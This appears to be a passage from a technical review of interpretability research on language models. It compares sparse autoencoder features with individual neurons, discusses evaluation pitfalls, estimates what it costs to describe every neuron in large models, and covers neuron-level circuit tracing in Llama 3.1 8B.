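A year after OpenAI's study, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. The stream is narrower than an MLP layer, so training took less compute. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

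The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in images. When the team held it at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The team also repeated the comparison with neurons. For 82 percent of the features sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the feature above 0.3, and automated descriptions of 100 random features were significantly better than those of 100 random neurons. These results are more relevant to large models than the one-layer result. However, Anthropic did not publish Sonnet's size, and if its neurons are gated, using one description for both positive and negative activations would have put the neurons at a disadvantage.

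Researchers have since trained dictionaries for many open models. As of 2026, Neuronpedia, a public platform for exploring model internals, lists SAEs for Google's Gemma 2, 3 and 4, several generations of Alibaba's Qwen, Olmo 3 7B and 32B, OpenAI's gpt-oss, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Google DeepMind and Alibaba made some of these themselves, and individual researchers contributed many of the others.

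### Training costs and reconstruction error

Neurons are already part of a model, but researchers have to train dictionaries separately, usually one for each layer, and train new ones for each new model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) needed about 12 hours on one A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, to train each SAE on models of two and eight billion parameters. At that rate, training a dictionary for each of the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B would take an affordable 16 days on a single chip.

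Complete dictionaries would cost much more. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues considered a layer of 10,000 neurons with a hundred features per neuron. Its SAE would have about 20 billion parameters, and they thought training such SAEs might cost more than training the model itself. Dictionaries need to be large to capture rare concepts. The Sonnet experiments suggested that finding a dedicated feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens takes a dictionary with around a billion working features. Sonnet could list every London borough, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 percent of them. About 65 percent of that dictionary's features were dead, meaning they never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2 percent in the smallest dictionary.

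The contributions of a layer's neurons add up to exactly what the layer outputs, but an SAE's reconstruction is approximate, so its features also leave part of what the layer does unexplained. In the one-layer model, replacing the real activations with the 4,096-feature reconstruction kept 79 percent of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides. With 131,072 features, it kept 94.5 percent. Bricken and colleagues think such percentages make the reconstruction look better than it is, since a model trained from scratch with a much smaller MLP can reach similar ones.

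### Splitting and absorption

The features in a dictionary also depend on its size. With 512 features, the one-layer model's dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 it had three, and larger dictionaries had still more. Of the three, one mostly fired on letters and another on digits. The third, which puzzled the team at first, fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. It can reveal real distinctions, as it did here, but there is no obvious size at which to stop enlarging the dictionary. One dictionary had over a hundred features that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts.

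Absorption is more misleading. Zhang and Wang define it as the failure of a feature for a general concept to activate on some specific cases because other features have taken over its role there. The training objective encourages this. Suppose a model represents "begins with L" and "is London" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and its activation vector on the token "London" is their sum. An SAE with one feature for each direction reconstructs the vector perfectly with two activations of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. If the London feature instead points halfway between the two directions, a single activation of 1.41 reconstructs the vector just as well, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The L feature no longer needs to activate on "London", and someone who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the first letter.

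*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured both effects in Google DeepMind's dictionaries for Gemma, using simple classifiers to recognise a word's first letter from only a few SAE features. Adding a second feature hardly helped for N but made the classifier much more accurate for L, a sign that the dictionary had split L into two features. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, which is a problem because researchers normally want an SAE to have more features, with fewer active at once.

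Zhang and Wang describe a related problem, in which several features write nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, a small open model, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Adding either feature's direction to the model's activations made the token "aim" more likely in most of the prompts the researchers tried. Someone who traces the model's behaviour to both features may be counting one cause twice.

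### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Dictionaries can also score well on models that have not been trained. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each sampled feature, then used the description to judge whether the feature fires on marked tokens in new text. The scores for trained and random models were often similar, and they differed more in the smallest models than in the larger ones.

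A random network has learned nothing about language, so its features can only reflect patterns in its input text. Most are simple and fire on one or a few tokens. The trained models' features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, but a score for how well a description predicts activations does not measure that change.

Bricken and colleagues had seen the same thing on a smaller scale. When they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained an SAE on it, the median automated score for predicting activations was higher than for the real model, because so many of the features responded to a single token. But when the test was to predict which tokens a feature makes more likely, the shuffled model's features did no better than chance. Descriptions of inputs alone are therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found something the model uses, and the same caution applies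 to descriptions of neurons.

### SAEs against simple baselines

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs find the right features by using artificial data whose true features were known. They generated activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, nearly all among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well even when most of the features it learns are wrong.

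A test on a real model, where nobody knows the true features, compared normal SAEs with handicapped ones. Some of the handicapped SAEs had decoder directions kept at or near their random starting values, and others had a random encoder. The handicapped SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 at editing particular facts. They were somewhat worse at reconstruction, explaining 79 percent of the variance rather than 85.

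Korznikov and colleagues conclude only that the usual scores are not enough to show that a dictionary is right. Their results do not show that SAEs learn nothing, because the handicapped versions still trained their other parts, and the directions that had to stay close to their starting values could turn by up to 37 degrees.

SAEs have also performed worse than simpler tools on practical tasks. AxBench, a Stanford benchmark for steering models, is subtitled "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders".

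### Are features less polysemantic than neurons?

The most direct recent comparison favours SAEs, but the "neurons" it tests are coordinates of the model's hidden state, whose axes are largely arbitrary, not MLP neurons. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) identified the 80 units in Gemma 2 2B that respond most strongly to each of four parts of speech. About 38 percent of these units were the same for all four, compared with about 18 percent in an SAE with 16,000 features. The paper also scored how well a unit's activations separate the four categories, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.34 in the model, 0.54 in the SAE and 0.60 in a larger SAE. However, any unit that fires on only one category scores 1, which favours units that seldom fire.

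Other work has found that many SAE features mix meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that 18 to 32 percent of active features in dictionaries for GPT-2 fail to distinguish between senses of the same word, and that a dictionary four times as large does no better. One feature fires about equally for different senses of 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "cell". The paper also reports that some of what researchers have counted as polysemanticity in neurons is a response to spelling. When the standard measures flagged a neuron as polysemantic on ambiguous words, about 57 percent of the pairs of inputs involved shared a word form and were not really different concepts.

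*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found mixtures of related concepts in SAE features too. Suppressing only part of a feature's activation range removed a concept about as well as switching the whole feature off, with less damage to other concepts and to the model's fluency. Zhang and Wang tested over 600 SAEs by having a language model rank three texts by how strongly they activate a feature, given only its description. The rankings were entirely correct 61.8 percent of the time for the quarter of features that account for the most activation, and 64.1 percent for the rest. Guessing would give 17 percent. The descriptions are therefore informative, but slightly less so for the most active features, which matter most when explaining a particular output.

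### Useful without being exact

Defenders of SAEs can accept most of this. Bricken and colleagues never claimed to have the one correct list of features, and took no position on whether features are the model's real building blocks or just a convenient description. They suggested that there may be no correct number of features, and that a small dictionary may still summarize a larger one. On this view, splitting changes how detailed the dictionary is without making it wrong.

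Fereidouni and colleagues found practical support for this when they tried to remove a concept from a model's processing while disturbing others as little as possible. Their own method weakens activations in proportion to how typical they are of the concept, and it worked better on SAE features than directly on the hidden state in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they switched units off entirely instead, SAE features did better in only 19 of 40. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also treats features as a usable substitute for neurons, in detecting machine-written text.

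This is a reasonable defence of SAEs as tools, but it weakens the case against neurons. The original argument was that neurons are the wrong units and that SAEs recover the right ones. If a dictionary only has to be useful, then so does a set of neurons, and neurons need no extra training and have no reconstruction error.

### From 512 neurons to a million

Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer model because it took little compute to study, probably had fewer features than a larger one, and had neurons whose effects on the output are almost linear. They acknowledged that this last property might make their results less likely to carry over to deeper models. They showed that an SAE can find coherent directions that someone looking at single neurons would miss, and the Sonnet results confirm that this is also possible in a large model.

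The median neuron's score of zero is harder to generalise. The model had only 512 neurons to handle everything from Arabic to legal notices, and the average neuron was active on 46 percent of tokens in random text. A neuron that is active almost half the time can hardly have a narrow meaning. GPT-2 XL has 600 times as many neurons, and a model with a million neurons has nearly 2,000 times as many, so each could be more specialised. Depth might also help, because earlier layers in a deep model can assemble a concept in the residual stream before a neuron reads it, whereas a one-layer model has only a single attention block before its neurons.

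However, larger models also have more to represent. Superposition depends on the number of features relative to the number of neurons, and nobody knows that ratio for either model. OpenAI's finding that simulation scores fell as models grew is evidence against the idea that larger models have clearer neurons. But those scores depended on the early-2023 version of GPT-4 and on a test that Chen has since shown to be a poor measure of a description's quality.

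## Llama 3.1 8B: describing every neuron, and what it costs

OpenAI's low scores for GPT-2 XL could have been due to the neurons, the early version of GPT-4 or the test. In October 2024, the research lab Transluce tried again with a newer model and a better pipeline. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described both poles of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about $21,000. By their measure, the descriptions were slightly better than those a human expert wrote.

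### Twenty-five candidates for each pole

The text came from a million chatbot conversations and ten billion tokens of web pages. The team cut it into excerpts of at most 95 tokens and gave the model the web text as if a user had typed it. For each neuron, they listed the excerpts with the most positive activations and, separately, those with the most negative. The two lists were often related. One neuron's most negative excerpts mention Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest, while its most positive ones mention the east coast and the eastern Sierra.

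The explainer, the model that writes the descriptions, then received 10 to 20 excerpts from one of the lists, with the most strongly activating tokens in double braces. OpenAI had given GPT-4 a number beside every token, but scores were lower when Transluce tried that format. The explainer wrote 25 candidate descriptions for each pole, and the pipeline kept the one with the highest simulation score.

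Choosing the best of many candidate descriptions helps because their scores vary widely. For the positive pole of neuron 8883 in layer 31, one candidate, a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. Four others, including one about stability and reliability and one about technical documentation, scored between 0.01 and 0.28.

Generating 25 candidate descriptions for each of 917,504 poles produces nearly 23 million, far too many to test with a large model and a long prompt. Choi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a simulator that takes a description and an excerpt and predicts an activation from 0 to 10 for every token in one pass. They tested each candidate on 25 excerpts that the explainer had not seen: the 20 with the strongest activations for that pole and 5 random ones.

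The team also fine-tuned the explainer. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap relative of GPT-4o, wrote 50 descriptions for each pole of 2,000 neurons, and the team trained it to produce the best of each 50 directly. Generating more candidates always helped, but with quickly diminishing returns, and the original GPT-4o-mini would have needed about 150 attempts to match the trained version's 50. An eight-billion-parameter Llama trained on the selected descriptions did slightly better than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. A model can therefore describe the neurons of another model its own size about as well as a tuned commercial model can, although the published descriptions come from GPT-4o-mini because it was quicker to run.

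### Against a human expert

For comparison, one of the researchers described 100 randomly chosen neurons, one pole each. The researcher could see the simulator's score and revise, and made three attempts per neuron on average. On fresh excerpts, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. The automated description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons. This took the researcher six hours. At that pace, one person working full time would need about 27 years to describe every pole in the model.

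The simulator had trained on descriptions much like the pipeline's own, which might have given those descriptions an advantage. When the team repeated the comparison with a larger Llama model that had no such training, the automated descriptions still scored higher, 0.38 to 0.34, but their score had dropped from 0.61. The same descriptions account for about 37 percent of the variance in activation with the first simulator and 14 percent with the second, so 0.61 doesn't measure how much we understand about the neurons.

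The average score dropped from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again, whereas in OpenAI's study scores fell steadily with depth. In layers 14 to 18 and in the last two layers, the scores formed two clusters, which may mean that some neurons have a good short description and others have none.

Choi and colleagues mostly tested descriptions on very strong activations, as OpenAI had. They noticed that the neurons contributing most to an output often had weaker activations than any in the excerpts, so the neurons' descriptions might not apply. They also found neurons with descriptions about the Bible that were active on unrelated text. Someone tracing an answer through the model would encounter both problems.

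### Why descriptions fail

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, examined Transluce's descriptions for a random sample of 1,000 neurons in layer 19. They used four measures, each of which can expose a fault that the others miss:

- Clarity compares the neuron's activations on new texts, which a language model writes to fit the description, with its activations on ordinary text.
- Responsiveness uses real texts with a range of activations. A language model judges which ones express the described concept, and the measure compares activations on those with activations on the rest.
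- Purity uses the same real texts to check whether the concept accounts for the neuron's strongest activations.
- Faithfulness is a causal test. The researchers multiply the neuron's activation by various factors, some of them negative, and measure how much more often the concept appears in what the model writes.

Clarity and responsiveness both equal |2P − 1|, where P is the chance that a text with the concept activates the neuron more than a text without it. Purity is the average precision. To calculate it, one ranks the texts from highest to lowest activation, computes the share of texts so far that have the concept at each text that has it, and averages those shares.

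Responsiveness and purity can differ widely. Suppose that 2 texts out of 100 have the concept, and that they rank third and fourth by activation. Each ranks above 96 of the 98 texts without the concept, so P is 0.98 and responsiveness is 0.96. The share of texts with the concept is 1/3 among the top three and 2/4 among the top four, and purity is the average of these, only 0.42. The neuron clearly responds to the concept, but its two strongest activations have some other cause.

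That is roughly what Puri and colleagues found in Llama. Many of Transluce's descriptions had high simulation scores but low purity. The top tenth by simulation score were barely better than the whole sample on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. Puri and colleagues' own descriptions had slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity. They suspect that training an explainer to maximise the simulation score made its descriptions worse on the other qualities. However, they wrote and tested their own descriptions on parts of the same text collection, while Transluce's came from different text with a chat header in front, which may explain some of the gap.

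The four measures also help distinguish a bad description from a neuron that is hard to describe. One feature responds to the idiom "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt". Sentences about belts don't activate it, so clarity is low, while responsiveness and purity are high because the real texts that activate it do contain the word. A more specific description would fix this. Another description captures a feature's main concept but has low purity because the feature also responds to other things. Rewording that concept won't help, so the description needs more than one part. A third description is too broad, which lowers both responsiveness and purity.

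Puri and colleagues also used the measures to compare neurons with SAE features in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. The comparison is fairer than most because the neurons are real MLP neurons and all the descriptions come from the same method.

| Units described | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE with 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
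| SAE with 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

The features were purer, as one would expect if SAEs separate concepts, but the neurons' descriptions were clearer. Many SAE features respond to something so specific that the explainer could describe it only approximately, and the problem was worse in the larger dictionary. The gap in purity between neurons and features is much smaller than in Anthropic's one-layer model, where the median neuron made no sense at all. The gap varies with depth, though, and in layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B the neurons' purity was only 0.43.

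The neurons scored only 0.01 on faithfulness, but their test was harder than the one for SAE features. The researchers scaled a neuron's current activation, which does little when the neuron is barely active, whereas they set SAE features to multiples of the highest activation they had seen. The measure also misses neurons that suppress a concept, and the descriptions cover only what activates a neuron.

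### More than one description per neuron

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* gives every neuron five descriptions. The method collects 1,000 excerpts from the top 1 percent of a neuron's activations and groups them into five clusters by meaning. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large Google model, then describes each cluster based on the 20 excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly. A neuron with one meaning should get five similar descriptions. For one such neuron, nearly all five were about units of time.

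To test a description, the researchers had a language model write texts that fit it, then measured how often the neuron was more active on those texts than on control texts. Chance is 0.5. In GPT-2 XL, the best of five descriptions averaged 0.85, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's single descriptions. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the best of five descriptions tends to score higher than a single one even if all of them are guesses. With descriptions assigned to neurons at random, the best of five still averaged 0.65. The average over all five real descriptions was also 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's.

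In Llama 3.1 8B, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* reports an average score of 0.71 for the best of five descriptions and 0.52 across all five, which is barely above chance. The paper gives no random baseline for Llama, but if it resembles the one for GPT-2 XL, most of the 0.71 comes from having five attempts. The scores may be low partly because the method ranks excerpts by their average activation over 512 tokens. A neuron that reaches 10 on one token and stays at zero on the others averages 0.02, so excerpts with the clearest examples can rank below ones with faint activity throughout. In a gated neuron, positive and negative activations can also cancel out. The poor result is therefore only weak evidence that Llama's neurons are hard to describe.

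*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of descriptions vary. GPT-4o drafts a long description that keeps every plausible cue, then splits it into separate conditions. A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar meanings and keeps one from each group. GPT-4o then revises each one in up to five rounds. In each round it writes eight versions, and a fine-tuned Llama simulator like Transluce's picks the best.

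Neurons in four layers of Llama 3.1 8B had average scores between 0.39 and 0.52 and about five meanings each. Those in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B had scores between 0.55 and 0.66 and two to three meanings each. Revision added 0.05 to 0.10 to these scores. Llama's scores are lower than Transluce's 0.61, but Liu and colleagues studied the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which are probably harder to describe than typical ones. Their only numerical comparison is with their own method without revision, so we don't know whether five descriptions predict a neuron's activations better than one.

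It is also unclear whether these neurons really have five meanings. For one neuron in layer 5, a single description in Transluce's style lists eight American college towns (Corvallis, Fort Collins, Auburn, Rolla, Cookeville, Pullman, Stillwater and Orono), with a note that a university or state often appears nearby. Liu and colleagues report three meanings for the same neuron: the token "Rolla", towns with notable institutions, and the names of populated places anywhere in the world. The third meaning includes the first two, and the single description is more informative than any of the three. A pipeline that splits descriptions will find several meanings in many neurons that have only one.

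*Neurons Speak in Ranges* proposes instead that different concepts activate a unit to different strengths. For each concept, it calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the unit's activations on texts about that concept, and assigns the concept the range from μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ. In science and technology news, one unit's typical activations occurred on articles about computer chips, its higher ones on technology stories about prices and subscriptions, and its lower ones on stories that touched on sport or world affairs.

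*Neurons Speak in Ranges* tested its ranges by trying to make Llama-3.2-3B fail to recognise one category of news without affecting the others. Setting 30 percent of the units in one layer to zero cut accuracy on the target category from 100 percent to about 7 percent, but accuracy on the other categories also fell by 66 percentage points. Setting the same units to zero only when their values were within the target's range did just as much damage to the target, while accuracy on the others fell by 48 points. It also did much less harm to the model's general ability to predict text. This is an improvement, but a loss of 48 points means that the ranges for different categories still overlap heavily. The method also needs texts already labelled by concept, so it can't discover what an unfamiliar unit does. The units are coordinates of the hidden state, so the result is not about MLP neurons.

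### The price of a complete set

Transluce's full run used 50.8 billion input tokens and 595 million output tokens, which cost $15,951, and 2,891 GPU-hours of simulation, which cost $5,174. Together, these come to 4.6 cents per neuron, or 2.3 cents per pole. Each neuron took about 111,000 input tokens because the explainer ran 25 times for each pole, with a prompt of roughly 2,200 tokens each time.

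The number of neurons in a model is the number of layers times the width of each MLP block, meaning the number of neurons in it. If n is the number of neurons, t the number of tokens per neuron and p the price of a token, describing them all costs

C = n × t × p

If describing each neuron took 12,000 tokens, enough for two or three prompts of Transluce's size for each pole, describing every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B would take 5.5 billion tokens. This would cost about $550 with an explainer priced at $0.10 per million tokens, and about $55,000 with one priced at $10 per million.

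Counting neurons takes slightly more arithmetic for the largest open models, which use a design called a mixture of experts. Instead of one MLP block, a layer has hundreds of smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. According to Moonshot AI's page for *Kimi K2 Thinking*, a model with a trillion parameters, 60 of its 61 layers use experts. Each of the 60 has 384 experts that the router chooses from and one that handles every token, and each expert has 2,048 neurons. The expert layers therefore contain 60 × 385 × 2,048 = 47,308,800 neurons, and the remaining layer adds 18,432. Each neuron has three weight vectors of 7,168 numbers, so 47.3 million neurons have about 1.02 trillion weights, which agrees with the stated size.

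Moonshot's newer *Kimi K3*, with 2.8 trillion parameters, has 92 expert layers with 898 experts each. If all the experts have the listed width of 3,072, those layers have about 254 million neurons.

| Model | Neurons | Illustrative cost at $0.10 | Illustrative cost at $10 | Cost at Transluce's 4.6 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 307,200 | $370 | $37,000 | $14,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 458,752 | $550 | $55,000 | $21,000 |
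| Gemma 3 27B | 1,333,248 | $1,600 | $160,000 | $61,000 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 47,327,232 | $57,000 | $5.7 million | $2.2 million |
| Kimi K3 | about 254 million | $300,000 | $30 million | $12 million |

The cost of describing every neuron grows in proportion to the number of neurons, whereas the number of possible groups of neurons grows far faster. For a model with a trillion parameters, the cost ranges from the price of a car to several million dollars, depending mostly on the quality of the explainer. That is a lot for a university group but very little for a company that trains such models. The old objection that there are too many neurons to describe no longer holds, at least if each neuron gets only one or two short descriptions.

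Better descriptions would multiply the cost. PRISM's five descriptions take up to 51,000 tokens of excerpts per neuron, four times the illustrative allowance, and cover only the positive pole. NeuronScope scores up to 40 versions of each meaning, so a neuron with five meanings takes up to 200, compared with Transluce's 25 per pole. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may make NeuronScope impractical for describing every neuron in a model. Paying for a larger explainer seems to help only a little. In Puri and colleagues' tests on SAE features, GPT-4o's descriptions scored 0.61 for clarity and 0.73 for purity, compared with 0.58 and 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini's.

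### Collecting the activations

These prices exclude running the model to find the excerpts, which is a substantial engineering problem when the model is spread over many chips. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives some idea of the cost. Goodfire recorded activations from Kimi K2 Thinking on 3 billion tokens to train an SAE.

The engineers modified SGLang, an open-source program for running large models quickly. To keep the chips busy, SGLang combines pieces of many texts into one batch and splits long texts across several batches, so the engineers had to record where each token came from and reassemble the texts afterwards. To move the activations off the chips without pausing the model, they copied each batch's activations to spare memory on the same chip, and a separate process later transferred them to disk. They ran the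 model only on existing text, which is much faster than generating new text one token at a time.

Goodfire processed 14,000 tokens per second on each eight-GPU machine. Ten of these machines took about six hours to process the 3 billion tokens, or roughly 480 GPU-hours. Transluce used about six times as many GPU-hours on simulation for a model less than a hundredth of the size. A simpler approach would have taken Goodfire close to a week on the same hardware.

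Goodfire recorded the residual stream after a single layer, which is only 7,168 numbers per token, and this took up 33 terabytes. Nine experts per layer process each token, so about 1.1 million of the model's neurons have an activation to record for each token, 157 times as many numbers. Storing them all would take around 5 petabytes. But writing descriptions only requires a running list of the strongest excerpts for each pole. With 20 excerpts per pole, the lists for the whole model would have fewer than 2 billion entries, which would fit on an ordinary disk. Updating the lists as the model runs would take extra computation, and Goodfire's figures don't show how much this would slow the model down.

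The amount of text is a harder limit, because finding enough examples for a neuron that responds to something rare requires a lot of text. Something that occurs once in 150 million tokens will appear about 20 times in 3 billion tokens. Finding 20 examples of something that occurs once in a billion tokens would require 20 billion tokens, or about 40 hours on the same ten machines, and testing the description would require more excerpts. A mixture of experts needs even more text. If the router spreads tokens evenly, each expert it chooses from handles one token in 48, so a typical neuron could fire on only about 62 million of the 3 billion tokens.

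## Llama 3.1 8B: circuits made of neurons

Even if many of a model's neurons are hard to describe, a particular answer may depend on only a few. Arora and colleagues, from Transluce and Stanford, tested this by tracing circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. A circuit is a small set of connected components that accounts for one behaviour. Most earlier work had built circuits from SAE features or from large components such as attention heads, because researchers believed circuits of neurons would be too big to be useful. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough for a simple grammatical task, roughly the same as the number of SAE features needed.

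### Faithfulness and completeness

The task is to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The prompts follow four sentence templates, some of which put a phrase or a relative clause between subject and verb. Each prompt has a partner with a singular subject in place of a plural one, or the reverse. For each template, the researchers chose neurons using 300 pairs and tested them on 40 others.

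They measured the model's preference, m, as its score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit, they set every neuron outside it to its average activation over a set of prompts and let the rest of the model run normally. Let m(M) be the preference of the intact model, m(C) the preference when only the circuit's neurons keep their real activations, m(C̄) the preference when only the other neurons keep theirs, and m(∅) the preference when all neurons are at their averages. With each m averaged over the test prompts,

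faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. Suppose m(M) is 4.5, m(∅) is 0.5, m(C) is 4.1 and m(C̄) is 0.9. Faithfulness is then 3.6 / 4 = 0.9, and completeness is 0.4 / 4 = 0.1. The circuit alone preserves 90 percent of the effect, and the rest of the model produces 10 percent without it.

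Both measures are necessary because a model may have two sets of neurons that can each do the whole task. A circuit containing only one set would have a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness would also be 1, because the other set could still do the task without it.

Faithfulness is also a harder test than altering a few neurons and checking whether the output changes. With hundreds of thousands of neurons to choose from, some small set will very likely change the output. A faithful circuit has to produce the behaviour while all the other neurons are fixed at values that don't depend on the prompt.

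### Measuring before the projection

In a circuit, the same neuron at two tokens counts as two units. A six-token prompt therefore has more than 2.7 million units, too many to ablate one at a time. Researchers instead use gradients to estimate each unit's effect, called its attribution. The gradient of m with respect to an activation is the rate at which m changes when the activation changes slightly. A backward pass through the model computes gradients for many units at once.

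A single gradient can be misleading, because the rate may be different at other values of the activation. The usual remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several values. Let v be a neuron's activation on the prompt and v′ its activation on the partner prompt. The method moves the activation from v′ to v in n equal steps and computes

attribution = (v − v′) × (1/n) Σ ∂m/∂v

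Arora and colleagues used ten steps, which took ten backward passes. They then built circuits of different sizes from the units with the highest attributions.

Their first change was to build circuits from neurons' activations, measured before the layer's final projection, instead of from the coordinates of the MLP block's output. At similar levels of faithfulness and completeness, circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, even though each layer has 14,336 activations and only 4,096 output coordinates.

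A neuron's output vector usually has nonzero values in nearly all 4,096 coordinates, so reproducing one neuron's effect can take thousands of output coordinates. The attributions fit this explanation. Attributions for neuron activations varied more and had more extreme values than those for output coordinates, so a few neurons could account for much of the effect.

### One backward pass instead of ten

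With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. The second change, switching to an attribution method called RelP, closed the gap. Arora and colleagues developed this method at the same time as Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) and adopted the name from the latter group's paper, *RelP*.

RelP needs only one backward pass. It computes gradients on a simplified version of the model that gives the same output on the prompt but treats the nonlinear parts as constants:

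- The normalising step divides a vector by a measure of its size. RelP keeps the divisor fixed at its value on this prompt.
- SiLU multiplies its input z by 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). RelP keeps the second factor fixed.
- Attention takes a weighted sum of information from different tokens. RelP keeps the weights fixed.
- A gated neuron multiplies two numbers that both depend on the residual stream. RelP halves the gradient through each.

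Halving makes the attributions add up to the quantity they are meant to explain. In the earlier example, a neuron with g·x = 3 and u·x = 2 had an activation of about 5.7. Without halving, the method would attribute 5.7 to the gate and another 5.7 to the other input, twice the actual total. The overcounting would double with each gated layer, so an effect that passed through ten of them would be counted 1,024 times.

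Researchers use the simplified model only to choose neurons, and they run all the tests of faithfulness and completeness on the original model. A bad approximation could therefore lead them to choose the wrong neurons, but it could not inflate the resulting circuit's scores on those tests.

In Jafari and colleagues' tests on models of up to 7 billion parameters, RelP estimated the effects of replacing activations more accurately than an ordinary gradient method, especially in the residual stream and MLP outputs. But on a benchmark for finding important attention heads and MLP blocks, Arora and colleagues' version of RelP and a simpler gradient method both had an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.74 for a random ranking.

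Keeping the attention weights fixed also limits what a circuit can explain. It can show that information about one token affected the prediction at a later token, but not why the model attended to the earlier one.

### Two hundred neurons

With RelP, about 200 neurons, less than 0.01 percent of the units across a six-token prompt, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP improved circuits of SAE features only slightly when the SAEs were trained on MLP outputs, and not at all when they were trained on the residual stream. As a result, neuron and feature circuits performed about equally well.

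The comparison may even have favoured the SAEs, because their circuits could include the SAE's reconstruction error as an additional unit. This error can carry a lot of information, but nobody knows how to interpret it.

The researchers also tested the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. Activations again gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs, about 100 times smaller in the 2-billion-parameter model, and came close to SAE features. A wider dictionary made little difference. In Llama, neurons also did well when the researchers chose them without partner prompts, using zero in place of v′. The method can therefore be applied to more text, since most real text has no natural partner.

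Two caveats apply to the figure of 200. The test sentences came from the same templates as the sentences used to choose the neurons, so the circuit may not handle agreement in ordinary writing. The figure also leaves out the connections between neurons, which are numerous. When the researchers started from the top 1,000 neurons and removed connections rather than neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80 percent.

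### From Dallas to Austin

A question that takes two steps, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", is a more interesting test. Researchers at Anthropic had already traced how a Claude model answers this question, using learned features instead of neurons, and found that it first identified Texas and then its capital.

Arora and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 50 questions of this kind. They kept neurons whose attribution was at least 0.5 percent of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens, and removed 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every task. The circuit for the Dallas question had 257 neurons. They picked out 23 neurons whose descriptions, taken from Choi and colleagues, were particularly meaningful, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Anthropic's circuit had the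 same six categories.

Two neurons represent the intermediate step, Texas: neuron 10965 in layer 6, at its negative pole, and neuron 3093 in layer 21, at its positive pole. When the researchers suppressed both, the model answered with the capital of a different state. This is good evidence that the model uses the state to find the capital, rather than going directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

The researchers tested each group by steering, which here means multiplying its activations by a constant. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way, but the "state" group did not change it. They chose a separate multiplier between −4 and 4 for each group, so the experiment shows the effect a group can have with a favourable multiplier, not how much it normally contributes.

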